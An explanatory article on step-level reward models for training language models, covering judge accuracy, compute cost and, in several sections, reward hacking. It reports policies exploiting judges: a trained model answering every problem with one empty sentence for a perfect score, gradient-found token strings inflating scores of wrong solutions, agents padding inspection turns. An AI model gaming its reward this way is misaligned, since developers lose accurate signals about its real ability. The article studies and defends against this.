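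A judge's accuracy on a fixed test partly predicts whether training with it will improve a policy. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at least 92% accurate improved a policy, and judges that were at most 81% accurate made it worse than it had been before training. If the judges' errors had been random and evenly divided between right and wrong answers, an accuracy of 81% would have meant a J of 0.62, which should be more than enough to learn from. The structure of the errors, or a very uneven mix of right and wrong answers in the test, must explain why the policy got worse. In another comparison, a verifier far more accurate than the standard rule-based checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

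Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted reward alongside the one used for training. In mathematics, a trusted reward is often available for final answers. For steps, people or a stronger model would have to label new samples as the policy changes, so checking a step reward requires some of the data it was meant to replace.

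## Errors that models learn to exploit, and ways to limit them

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't settle the third premise, because training changes what the policy writes. A more direct test is to train a policy on the judge's scores alone and track how often its answers are right. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues did this with two open process reward models in *Reward Under Attack* (2026), after running two milder tests.

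The two models measure different quantities. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM predicts value, so the researchers used its score after the last step as the score for the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the Qwen team's model that did well on ProcessBench, checks steps for errors, so they used its lowest step score.

### Edited solutions and optimised text

For the first test, GPT-4o edited existing solutions or the accompanying questions. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the 7-billion-parameter version of each reward model.

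| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models correctly ignored changes of wording. The other edits should have lowered the scores a lot, but several did not. A correct solution to the baker problem doesn't answer a question about the length of a rope, but its arithmetic is still correct, so a judge that checks each line by itself would find no error. Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork's model as reliable at penalizing mismatched questions, although on these averages it penalized them less than Qwen's did.

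The second test used the reward model's gradients, which show how each change of token would affect the score, to search for short pieces of text that raise the score of a wrong solution. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, adding 100 tokens raised the average score of eight wrong AIME solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the average for eight solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The added tokens were mostly connecting words, such as "therefore", and formatting.

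The larger models were harder to exploit. On the new problems, the score from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the score from Qwen's model fell. Tiwari and colleagues think taking the minimum step score protected Qwen's model, since extra text that improves one step's score can lower another's.

### Training on step scores alone

In the third test, the researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, with the step score as the only reward. When the small Skywork model was the judge, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%, or about one problem in 30.

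With Qwen's model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

That sentence contains no error, so a model that scores correctness gives it a perfect score, and because it is the only step, the minimum over steps is also perfect. A model that scores value should have rated it low, because announcing a solution doesn't make reaching one more likely. Qwen's resistance to optimised text gave no protection here, because the added tokens had to raise the score of a solution that already contained a mistake, whereas the policy could avoid mistakes by leaving out the solution. ProcessBench doesn't test for this, since its solutions are real attempts at the problems.

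The policy trained with Skywork's model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of its higher reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to 2025 AIME problems rephrased without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Rephrasing had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores for ordinary solutions by only 0.02, so the policy had evidently found wording that this judge scores more highly. The 57% of the gain that survived rephrasing may reflect better partial solutions, or content that the judge scores highly but that doesn't lead to a solution, so it isn't necessarily an improvement in reasoning.

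These experiments show that a policy can exploit a step reward within a few hundred updates, but they are an unusually hard test. The problems were far too difficult for a policy of this size, and nearly all its rollouts failed. An outcome reward would therefore have provided almost no signal, so the step reward did not displace much useful learning. The experiments also had no outcome reward to discourage empty or wrong solutions. Setlur and colleagues and PRIME both reported gains from step rewards, but they combined them with outcome rewards.

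### DeepSeek's objections

Exploitation was one of the reasons DeepSeek-AI gave in 2025 for dropping process reward models. The company had trained with step rewards for *DeepSeekMath* a year earlier, but *DeepSeek-R1* lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what a step is.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
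- A learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", the usual term for exploiting a faulty reward. Retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the whole procedure.

DeepSeek-AI found process reward models useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their advantages were small compared with the extra computation. DeepSeek-AI gives no figures in its discussion and says its failure doesn't prove that the approach can't work.

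The third objection applies equally to learned models that score whole answers, and R1's developers avoided both kinds for reasoning tasks. They did use learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, which no simple program can check. They used these models only for the final 400 of the 1,700 updates in the last training stage, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek used a learned judge after all, to train a policy that writes mathematical proofs (*DeepSeekMath-V2*; Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). A proof has no final answer to compare with a reference, and a model trained only on final answers still often produces invalid proofs. DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists its faults, and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The score covers the whole proof rather than each step, which avoids the first two objections.

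The third objection still applied, and much of the method responds to it. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier earned a reward for predicting their scores. It could predict a score correctly while inventing faults, so the researchers trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 by the meta-verifier's own assessment, and its score predictions stayed as accurate as before.

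The policy's reward also depends on how well it assesses its own proof. Apart from a check of the format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\, s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\, m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the policy gives itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. If a proof is worthless and the policy accurately explains why, it earns 0.24. If it claims that the same proof is perfect, it earns nothing.

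As the policy improved, its proofs became harder to judge, and the researchers retrained the verifier on them. To label a new proof, they ran the verifier many times and checked each reported fault further. They gave the proof the lowest score supported by enough confirmed reports, or full marks if they confirmed none. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

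Mathematicians graded the finished model's proofs, giving evidence from outside the training loop. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. These results relied on a large search, with at least 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 verifications of each. Still, a policy that had only learned to fool its verifier could not have achieved them. Shao and colleagues did not report a run with a fixed verifier, so it is unclear how much retraining the verifier contributed.

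DeepSeek therefore changed its position on learned rewards for reasoning, at least for proofs, but did not return to step rewards. It is still concerned about exploitation. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) describes a September paper by the company's founder, Wen-Feng Liang, on agents that exploit loopholes during training instead of solving problems as intended.

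### Using the reward model only when every rollout fails

When a program can check final answers, a developer can use the step reward only on problems where the outcome reward provides no signal. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, May 2026) uses ordinary GRPO when a group of rollouts contains both correct and incorrect answers, and switches to the process reward model when every rollout fails.

In those groups, each step's credit is its own score $r$ plus the scores of all later steps in the rollout, standardised over the group:

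$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \operatorname{mean}(c)}{\operatorname{std}(c)}$$

The table compares this method with several alternatives. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the reward model was the same Qwen model that Tiwari and colleagues tested.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Product of the step scores, for all groups | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
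| Product of the step scores, only if every rollout fails | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate's step credit, for all groups | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

Using the reward model as the main reward lowered the GSM8K score by 40 points. Restricting the same reward to failed groups recovered nearly all of those points, so the restriction matters more than the details of how VeriGate assigns credit.

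VeriGate improves modestly on the outcome reward. Its scores on six benchmarks average 27.8%, compared with 24.8% for the outcome reward. Agrawal and colleagues report an average gain of about 20%, but this is an average of the relative gains on each benchmark, and a large part of it comes from the AMC. On MATH-500, a corrected version of GRPO without any step reward scored 44.4%, higher than VeriGate.

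With a 7-billion-parameter policy, even the unrestricted step reward did little harm. Accuracy on GSM8K was 92.0%, compared with 92.3% for the outcome reward. The larger policy was also trained differently, so this result doesn't show that larger policies are safer. Its training changed only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how far the policy could move towards outputs the reward model scored highly.

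The step reward still applies often under this rule. Before training, the small policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH training problems, and after one pass of ordinary GRPO it still failed every attempt on 39.9%. On DAPO-MATH, a harder collection, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%. The judge is also least reliable on these problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on DAPO-MATH.

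VeriGate comes with a proof that it removes one route to exploitation. If a habit adds the same amount to every credit $c$ in a group, or multiplies every credit by the same positive factor, standardising cancels the change. But while a trick is spreading, only some rollouts contain it, so the change is not uniform. The proof also does not cover a habit that adds a constant to every step score. With three steps, an extra 0.1 per step raises the first step's credit by 0.3 but the last step's by only 0.1.

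The same sums favour early steps even when later steps score just as well. If every rollout has three steps and each step scores 0.5, the credits are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Cheng and colleagues identified this weakness in their example of a policy that learned only to plan. In VeriGate's experiments, however, the version without the sums scored slightly lower.

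Training only on problems that the policy always failed is the most favorable setting for the step reward. Agrawal and colleagues collected 2,969 such problems from MATH. After training on them, the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 was 20.0% with the outcome reward, 36.4% with the product of step scores, and 35.0% with VeriGate. The outcome reward gives almost no signal on these problems, so even an exploitable step reward can be better. All three results were below the 39.8% from training on the full set with the outcome reward.

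### Phasing out the step reward

A developer can also use the step reward everywhere but stop before the policy learns to exploit it. Zhao, Cao and Hu tested this in October 2026 on agents that edit film trailers (*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*). The tasks ranged from choosing shots to a "fine cut", in which the agent adds sound and transitions. The untrained agent averaged 87 turns on a fine cut and 15 to 22 on the other tasks.

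The policy was Qwen3.5-9B, trained for 50 updates on 716 tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every turn, and the researchers added the standardised turn score, with a weight of 0.5, to the usual GRPO advantage. The weight stayed fixed in one run and fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 in another, so later updates in that run used only the outcome reward. The table gives results on 81 tasks from films outside the training set, with four attempts at each.

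| Training | Choosing shots | Fine cut | All tasks | Rollouts that hit a limit | Tool calls per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Step reward, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Step reward, phased out | 0.804 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% | 100 |

With the fixed weight, 44.1% of rollouts reached a limit before the agent had finished. The turn scores encouraged the agent to look at more footage and reason for longer, which probably helped at first. But at each turn the agent can inspect something else or deliver its work, and a judge that gives high scores to careful inspection favours inspecting every time. After update 30, the step reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

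Phasing out the step reward avoided most of this damage, and the agent kept some of the useful habits. It looked at more frames per rollout than an agent trained on the outcome reward alone (about 130, compared with 84) and corrected itself more often.

Almost all the benefit over the outcome reward came on the fine-cut task. The judge rated only 17% of the untrained agent's turns on that task as good and 36% as bad, while good turns far outnumbered bad ones on the other tasks. A single reward for the whole rollout is least informative when good and bad turns are mixed like this.

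The fine cut is also the task with the least dependable outcome reward. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, determines its entire score and also supplied the outcome reward during training, so part of the gain could come from exploiting this second judge. A program scored the two simplest tasks, choosing shots and putting them in order. The phased-out reward did 0.017 worse than the outcome reward on choosing shots and 0.052 better on ordering them, which are small differences for 29 tasks.

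Choosing the timing is also difficult. Zhao and colleagues chose the period from update 20 to 30 after seeing how the fixed-weight run went wrong. A developer with a new task would need a similar trial run, and an outcome reward to detect when the two scores begin to diverge.

A constant step reward doesn't always fail. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Liu, November 2026) used a general-purpose model to answer one yes-or-no question about each step with a probability. Adding the standardised answers to the outcome advantage raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent by more than 20 points on simulated household tasks and more than 10 on web shopping. The trained agents took fewer idle actions, whereas the film editors had made more and more tool calls. This may be because the two judges rewarded different things. Liu found that the scores identified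 useful steps even in failed rollouts, while the editing judge seems to have rewarded diligence whether or not it helped finish the task.

### Taking the minimum

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, takes the minimum step score, which stops a policy from gaining by padding its solutions. In their experiments, training still went wrong in two other ways.

In one case, the policy wrote its whole solution as one extremely long step because of how training calculated the baseline, the average it subtracts from each reward. Calculating the baseline step by step penalized solutions with many steps more than equally good ones with few. With the whole solution in one step, the judge could give only one score, which defeats the purpose of judging steps.

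In the other case, the policy wrote no solution steps, only meaningless text that scored well. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can't lower the score of a harmless opening when no solution follows. The empty sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, which also used the minimum, is an example of the same failure.

To remedy this, Cheng and colleagues added a reward for correct final answers, which an empty solution can't earn. The remedy still depended on the balance between the step reward and the final-answer reward. When the team doubled the step reward, training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed at update 365, and both reward and accuracy dropped suddenly.

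It is hard to predict how a policy will exploit a reward model from the reward model alone. Tiwari and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues both trained the same policy against the same Qwen reward model. One policy ended up writing a single sentence. For the other, wrong solutions that scored high tended to be longer than those that scored low, with more steps and certain recurring words. The two projects used different problems, and one combined the step scores by taking the minimum while the other used the product.

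### Updating the judge

Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement from the PRIME project where a fixed reward model became less accurate as training went on. PRIME counters this by continually retraining the reward model on checked answers. If a trick starts to produce high scores for wrong answers, the next update should lower those scores. This retraining does not address bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

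Developers can also train a judge on known tricks. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched for short texts that led a judge of whole answers to accept wrong ones, and then trained the judge to reject them. Retraining cut the average number of false acceptances per GRPO run from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen before recurred. But the retrained judge was still not reliable in general, since a new search found other texts that it accepted in 9 to 31% of cases.

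### Tasks without a trusted check

Most of these remedies leave the final decision to an outcome check, and the step reward only helps the policy to satisfy it.

| Remedy | How it limits exploitation | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Step reward only when every rollout fails | Tricks earn nothing on problems that are sometimes solved | An outcome check for every rollout |
| Phasing out the step reward | Tricks stop earning rewards partway through training | An outcome reward that can take over |
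| Minimum step score plus outcome reward | Extra steps add nothing, and empty solutions lose the outcome reward | An outcome check and a suitable balance |
| Retraining the judge on checked answers | Scores fall for tricks that lead to wrong answers | An outcome check for every rollout |
| Retraining the judge on expert and automatic labels | The judge learns from the policy's new solutions | Experts at the start and many verifications |
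| Training the judge on known tricks | Known triggers stop working | A search for tricks, repeated as new ones appear |

Only the last two can work without a trusted check of outcomes. This matters because the case for step rewards is otherwise strongest where such checks are missing, as in proofs, research, medical advice or writing. In competition mathematics, the outcome reward already works fairly well, and a protected step reward adds a few points.

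DeepSeekMath-V2 is the best evidence that a learned judge can be good enough for one of these tasks. But proofs are easier to judge than work with less firm standards, such as film trailers. Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a fault in a proof, and a second reader can confirm one.

Researchers can also detect exploitation by scoring the policy's output with a second reward model that was not used in training. Agrawal and colleagues compared two policies that each solved fewer than 2% of the test problems. The policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 with the Qwen judge used to train it, but only 0.03 with a judge trained on Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 with the Qwen judge and 0.14 with the Math-Shepherd judge. A large gap between the two judges' scores is a warning sign, and finding it requires no reference answers.

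Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models used together as judges provide about as much information as two independent judges. Using the policy's own majority answer as the reference is no more reliable. In one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 updates, while the reward kept rising.

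A small number of trustworthy labels can make a large difference if developers choose carefully which problems to label. In another experiment from the survey, labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. The quality of the judge also matters. When a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

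Evidence on these defences is still limited. Of the 58 studies in the survey, only seven test a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, and each of those covers one task or a few models. The trusted judge may also be exploitable. In one study, policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger model used as ground truth, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

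## Whether step rewards repay their computing cost

The fourth premise is that training with step rewards costs less than collecting demonstrations. Researchers have rarely compared these costs, but several have compared step rewards with outcome rewards on the same computing budget. Outcome rewards don't need demonstrations either, so if they train a better policy with the same amount of computing, there is no reason to use step rewards.

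### What continuations cost

Step rewards based on sampled continuations take more computation with each point the developer samples from. Suppose a developer cuts a rollout at five evenly spaced points and samples four continuations from each. The developer credits the text between two neighboring cuts with the change in the share of continuations that succeed, then discards all 20 continuations.

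A continuation from an early cut is nearly as long as the whole rollout, and one from a late cut is short, so the average is about half a rollout. With $n$ cuts and $k$ continuations per cut, a rollout of $L$ tokens therefore takes about

$$L\left(1 + \frac{nk}{2}\right)$$

tokens in total. Five cuts with four continuations each make this $11L$, and the continuations account for 10/11 of it, or 91%.

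Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this design in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* and measured the same share, 91%. Their token budget and number of updates imply about 3,830 tokens per rollout with continuations and 330 without.

### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

The study consists of 1,668 training runs on six small models. Singh and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and main comparisons for each part. The central experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on hard MATH problems with numeric answers, using eight problems per update and eight rollouts per problem. One set of runs used the outcome reward alone, and the other added the step reward.

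Each run could generate up to 12.25 million tokens, including continuations, which was enough for 584 updates with the outcome reward and 50 with the step reward. The step reward was ahead by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates, but behind by 14.3 points once both runs had used all their tokens.

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with twelve new random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a run) and tried fewer continuations. Training with the outcome reward made 599 updates this time. The last three columns give the step reward's accuracy minus the outcome reward's, in points.

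| Continuations per cut | Share of all tokens | Updates | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

The comparison at equal updates stops after 50 updates. At that point, training with the outcome reward has used less than a tenth of its total tokens, and most of the improvement comes later.

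The step reward compares better with the outcome reward on training time than on token counts. Software can generate many continuations at once, and the policy never trains on them, so a step-reward run with four continuations per cut took 0.14 hours on one processor, compared with 0.43 hours for the outcome reward. But when Singh and colleagues stopped the outcome-reward runs after 0.14 hours, those runs were still ahead in all twelve seeds.

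With the same number of tokens, the step reward also trailed by 8 to 10 points on three Qwen3 models and by 9.8 points on GSM8K. Palandye and colleagues found a gain on GSM8K, which is consistent with this result because their program compared steps with worked solutions and needed no continuations.

In another experiment, four versions of the step reward got at least as much training time as the outcome reward, and longer solutions were allowed. None beat the outcome reward. The version with four continuations per cut trailed by 3.3 points, and the version with one trailed by 1.1, which is small enough to be chance. Training on the continuations instead of discarding them did worse, trailing by 5.2 points, because each update then took 45 seconds instead of 6.

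### Why the right direction was not enough

A developer can test a step reward before a long training run by checking whether its update changes the policy in the direction that raises accuracy. Singh and colleagues measured the agreement between these two directions with a cosine, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. They looked only at the part of the update that an outcome reward could not produce by reweighting whole rollouts. The cosine averaged 0.84 but fell to about zero when they shuffled the step scores within each rollout, so the agreement depended on crediting the right steps.

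The step reward did not improve training, even ignoring the computing it required. In a separate set of runs with 32 updates each, adding it with a low weight made a difference of at most three points. With a high weight, the policy ended 12.4 points below one trained on the outcome reward.

In the high-weight runs, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% while the cosine stayed above 0.96. The policy's choice of tokens became much more random, and by the usual measure of distance, the policy moved about 30 times as far from the starting model as in the low-weight runs. A gradient gives the best direction for a very small change to the current policy, but not how far the policy can safely move in that direction, so a large weight on the step reward can push it too far. Singh and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with over-optimising the reward.

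A second test, called gradient efficiency, estimates how much a single update could improve accuracy after allowing for noise. With four continuations per cut, updates from the step reward were 1.56 times as efficient as those from the outcome reward. But each step-reward update used about eleven times as many tokens, so the step reward was only about 0.14 times as efficient per token.

Measuring the values more accurately would hardly help. With four continuations per cut, randomness in the continuations contributed only 4% of the average squared size of an update, so perfect value estimates would make updates only about 4% more efficient. This is why one continuation per cut was almost as good per update as four, and much better per token. The remaining noise presumably comes from which problems and rollouts are in the batch.

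Singh and colleagues used the efficiency test to predict accuracy during training. It ranked the three versions in the right order, but its predictions were too high for all three, by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average. Errors of that size are as large as the gains a developer would be looking for.

### Predicting value and choosing problems

A critic is a model that predicts the value of a partial solution without sampling continuations. Singh and colleagues fitted a very simple critic to the policy's internal activity. Its predictions were rough, with an average squared error of 0.057, compared with 0.010 for four sampled continuations and 0.076 for always guessing the average.

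With equal tokens, crediting each segment with the change in the critic's predicted value gave accuracy 0.4 points below the outcome reward, a difference that could be due to chance. Subtracting the predicted value from the final reward gave accuracy 0.7 points above it. But fitting the critic made training nearly a quarter slower, and with equal training time the first method was 1.2 points below the outcome reward and the second was 0.7 points below.

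The same kind of prediction was more useful for choosing problems. For each update, the researchers drew 24 candidate problems, predicted the policy's success rate on each, and trained on the six closest to 50% plus two random ones. This generates no extra tokens, because the policy only reads the candidates. With the same number of tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the same training time, it rose by 1.0 and 0.5. Both gains persisted with new seeds and on 1,543 other test problems. Choosing at random from the same 24 candidates didn't produce these gains.

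Selecting problems of medium difficulty increased the share of groups with a useful signal by 8 to 19 points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some of them, so the larger share doesn't by itself explain the gains. Selection helped mainly where the policy was likely to fail more than half of the candidate problems, so that choosing problems near a 50% success rate meant choosing easier ones. Five of six preregistered tests agreed with this account. The exception was a small Llama model, which didn't show the predicted gain.

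Doubling the initial learning rate, which requires no extra computing, brought the ordinary outcome reward within half a point of problem selection on both models. Problem selection's advantage also shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 when Qwen3-0.6B trained for twice as long. A gain of a point or two is therefore weak evidence for a step reward unless the researchers also tuned the outcome-only run.

### How far the result extends

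Singh and colleagues used models with at most 4 billion parameters, which wrote solutions of at most 768 tokens. The math problems had numeric answers that a program could check. Before training, the models they used to test step rewards solved between 22% and 62% of the test problems. These are fairly good conditions for an outcome reward, because 38 to 50% of groups on three of the Qwen models contained both right and wrong answers, and short solutions have few steps to divide the credit among.

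The length limit probably exaggerated the largest deficit. In the central experiment, the 380-token limit cut off 73% of the untrained policy's solutions. The policy therefore also had to learn to finish within the limit, and it had only 50 updates with the step reward to do so. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points instead of 14.3.

The study also didn't test a separately trained process reward model, which reads each rollout instead of generating 20 more. Setlur and colleagues got their sixfold speed-up with such a model. Building one requires sampling before training, so a fair comparison would have to include the computation used for that sampling.

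### VinePPO

Sampling continuations saved time overall in an earlier experiment. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on MATH and GSM8K, sampling nine continuations from each step. It compared this method with ordinary PPO, which trains a value network to score the steps instead. Sampling made each round of training up to five times slower for the small model and up to twice as slow for the large one. On MATH, however, it needed far fewer updates, and it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the large one.

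PPO is an easier baseline to beat than GRPO because it uses a value network, which GRPO doesn't have, and that network worked badly. Given five possible next steps, it picked the best one only slightly more often than chance for most of training, and it doubled the memory needed. VinePPO was also more accurate than GRPO, but that comparison gave each method 64 rollouts per question and didn't count VinePPO's continuations toward the 64. The published timings compare VinePPO only with PPO.

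The two studies disagree about how many continuations to use. Going from one to three to nine made VinePPO faster overall, whereas Singh and colleagues did best with one. Reusing samples may explain part of the difference, since PPO-style training can take several optimisation steps on each batch and so gets more out of every set of continuations. In small pilot runs by Singh and colleagues, reuse raised the step reward's accuracy by 7.7 points and lowered the outcome reward's by 5.9.

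Their version of VinePPO, with four optimisation steps per batch, scored only 1.1 points below the outcome reward at equal training time. They changed the number of continuations, where the continuations started and much of the training recipe, so this is not a replication.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps hardly change the chance of success. Sampling after every step therefore uses most of its tokens on steps that make little difference. A method that could predict which steps were worth checking might do much better.

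### Long agent tasks

On long tasks, a step reward can reduce the computing needed for training. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,170 tasks for agents that work at a command line, such as turning six months of damaged retail records into a clean database. For each task, a program creates the correct data and corrupts a copy for the agent. The program has the correct output for every stage, so it can score the agent's files after each turn without continuations or a judge. An untrained 27-billion-parameter model completed only about 3% of the tasks.

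If $\Phi(s_t)$ is the progress score after turn $t$, from 0 to 1, the reward for that turn is a quarter of the change in $\Phi$. Over a rollout of $T$ turns, these changes telescope, so the total is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{task passed}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

Safe reward shaping would set the final potential to zero. Hu and colleagues deliberately keep the final potential, because otherwise all failed rollouts would earn the same total reward. A policy that succeeds slightly less often but gets further when it fails can therefore earn more reward than one that succeeds more often. They prove that this can happen only if the two policies' success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

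One check used 24 groups of eight rollouts on a database task. None of the 192 rollouts passed, so the outcome reward would have provided no signal, but the progress scores differed within every group.

They then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards and tested it on 18 long tasks from another source. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour.

| Reward | GPU-hours per update | Average score | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
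|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| Outcome only | 16.7 | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| Outcome plus change in progress | 9.0 | 0.29 | 2 of 18 |
| Outcome plus current progress | 9.7 | 0.29 | 1 of 18 |

The step reward nearly halved the computation needed for an update, probably because training discards far fewer rollouts than with the outcome reward alone. The training procedure discards any group in which all rollouts earn the same reward, and samples new groups until it has enough.

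The evidence for better results is weaker than the evidence that updates take less compute. Hu and colleagues ran each version once, the versions differed by only one solved task, and they report compute per update instead of matching total compute. Rewarding current progress at every turn also led to longer rollouts that more often ran out of space before the agent submitted its work, much as summed values reward padding.

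Other work on long tasks supports the same conclusion. *Temporal GRPO* (2026) trained robots to handle objects and gave credit to each stage of a task instead of the whole attempt. With the same number of rollouts per update, this raised the success rate for tasks of every length, with a clear gain on the longest. According to *T1* (2026), which trains command-line agents, one batch of rollouts takes hundreds of hours of computer time, and a pass-or-fail reward extracts a single bit from each rollout. *T1* therefore rewards the number of automatic tests that the finished work passes and uses a critic to spread the credit over the turns. *AgentOPSD* (2026) estimates the value of each turn from a single pass through a teacher model, so it needs no extra rollouts or separately trained critic.

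The best reward may also depend on model size. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared frequent and infrequent rewards on travel planning, using the same data and settings for each. According to the summary in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), small models benefited from rewards that changed in stages over training, while larger ones learned faster from simpler, frequent rewards.

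### Length and rare success

Step rewards should be more useful for longer solutions, because an outcome reward spreads its credit over more steps. But if a developer samples continuations after every step, the number of tokens grows with the square of the solution's length. The software-repair agent in Zhang's survey uses 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per rollout. Sampling four continuations from each of the 63 points between turns would bring the total for one rollout to about 16.6 million tokens, more than the 12.25 million that Singh and colleagues allowed for an entire run in their central experiment.

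Continuing an agent's work from a given turn is harder in practice than continuing a piece of text. Besides giving the policy the partial text again, the developer has to restore the files and programs as they were at that turn.

A step reward can justify more compute when success is rare. At a success rate of 50%, the outcome reward gives a useful signal in nearly every group of eight rollouts, so a step reward can justify its extra compute only by improving credit assignment. At 1%, the outcome reward gives a useful signal in only one group in 13. A step reward that gave a useful signal in every group could then use up to 13 times as much compute per group and still provide as many useful groups for the same total compute.

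The policy's own continuations can't exploit this advantage when success is very rare, because nearly all of them fail, as in the five-move example. The knowledge of what counts as progress then has to come from outside the policy. In Hu and colleagues' work, that knowledge included a complete correct answer to every task.

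## Step rewards, valid reasoning and the honesty of written reasoning

An outcome reward accepts invalid reasoning that reaches the right answer, like the false subtraction in rollout B of the baker example. A developer may therefore want step rewards even where an outcome reward takes less computing and produces more right answers. Invalid reasoning does little harm if people only use the answer, but it matters if they will check the solution, learn from it, or rely on the same reasoning in cases where it would give a wrong answer.

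In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that outcome and step feedback produced similar accuracy on grade-school problems, and that outcome feedback needed less labelling. They also reduced the share of right-answer solutions that contained reasoning errors to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier system, but this required either step feedback or a learned reward model that imitated it.

### Shortcuts on hard science problems

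Much stronger models still reach right answers without deriving them. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026) examined solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems for shortcuts, which replace an essential step with a guess, a numerical search, or a recalled formula checked against a few facts. A panel of three language models flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level, and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. On the harder problems, the share of right answers that came from shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, the weakest of the eleven models.

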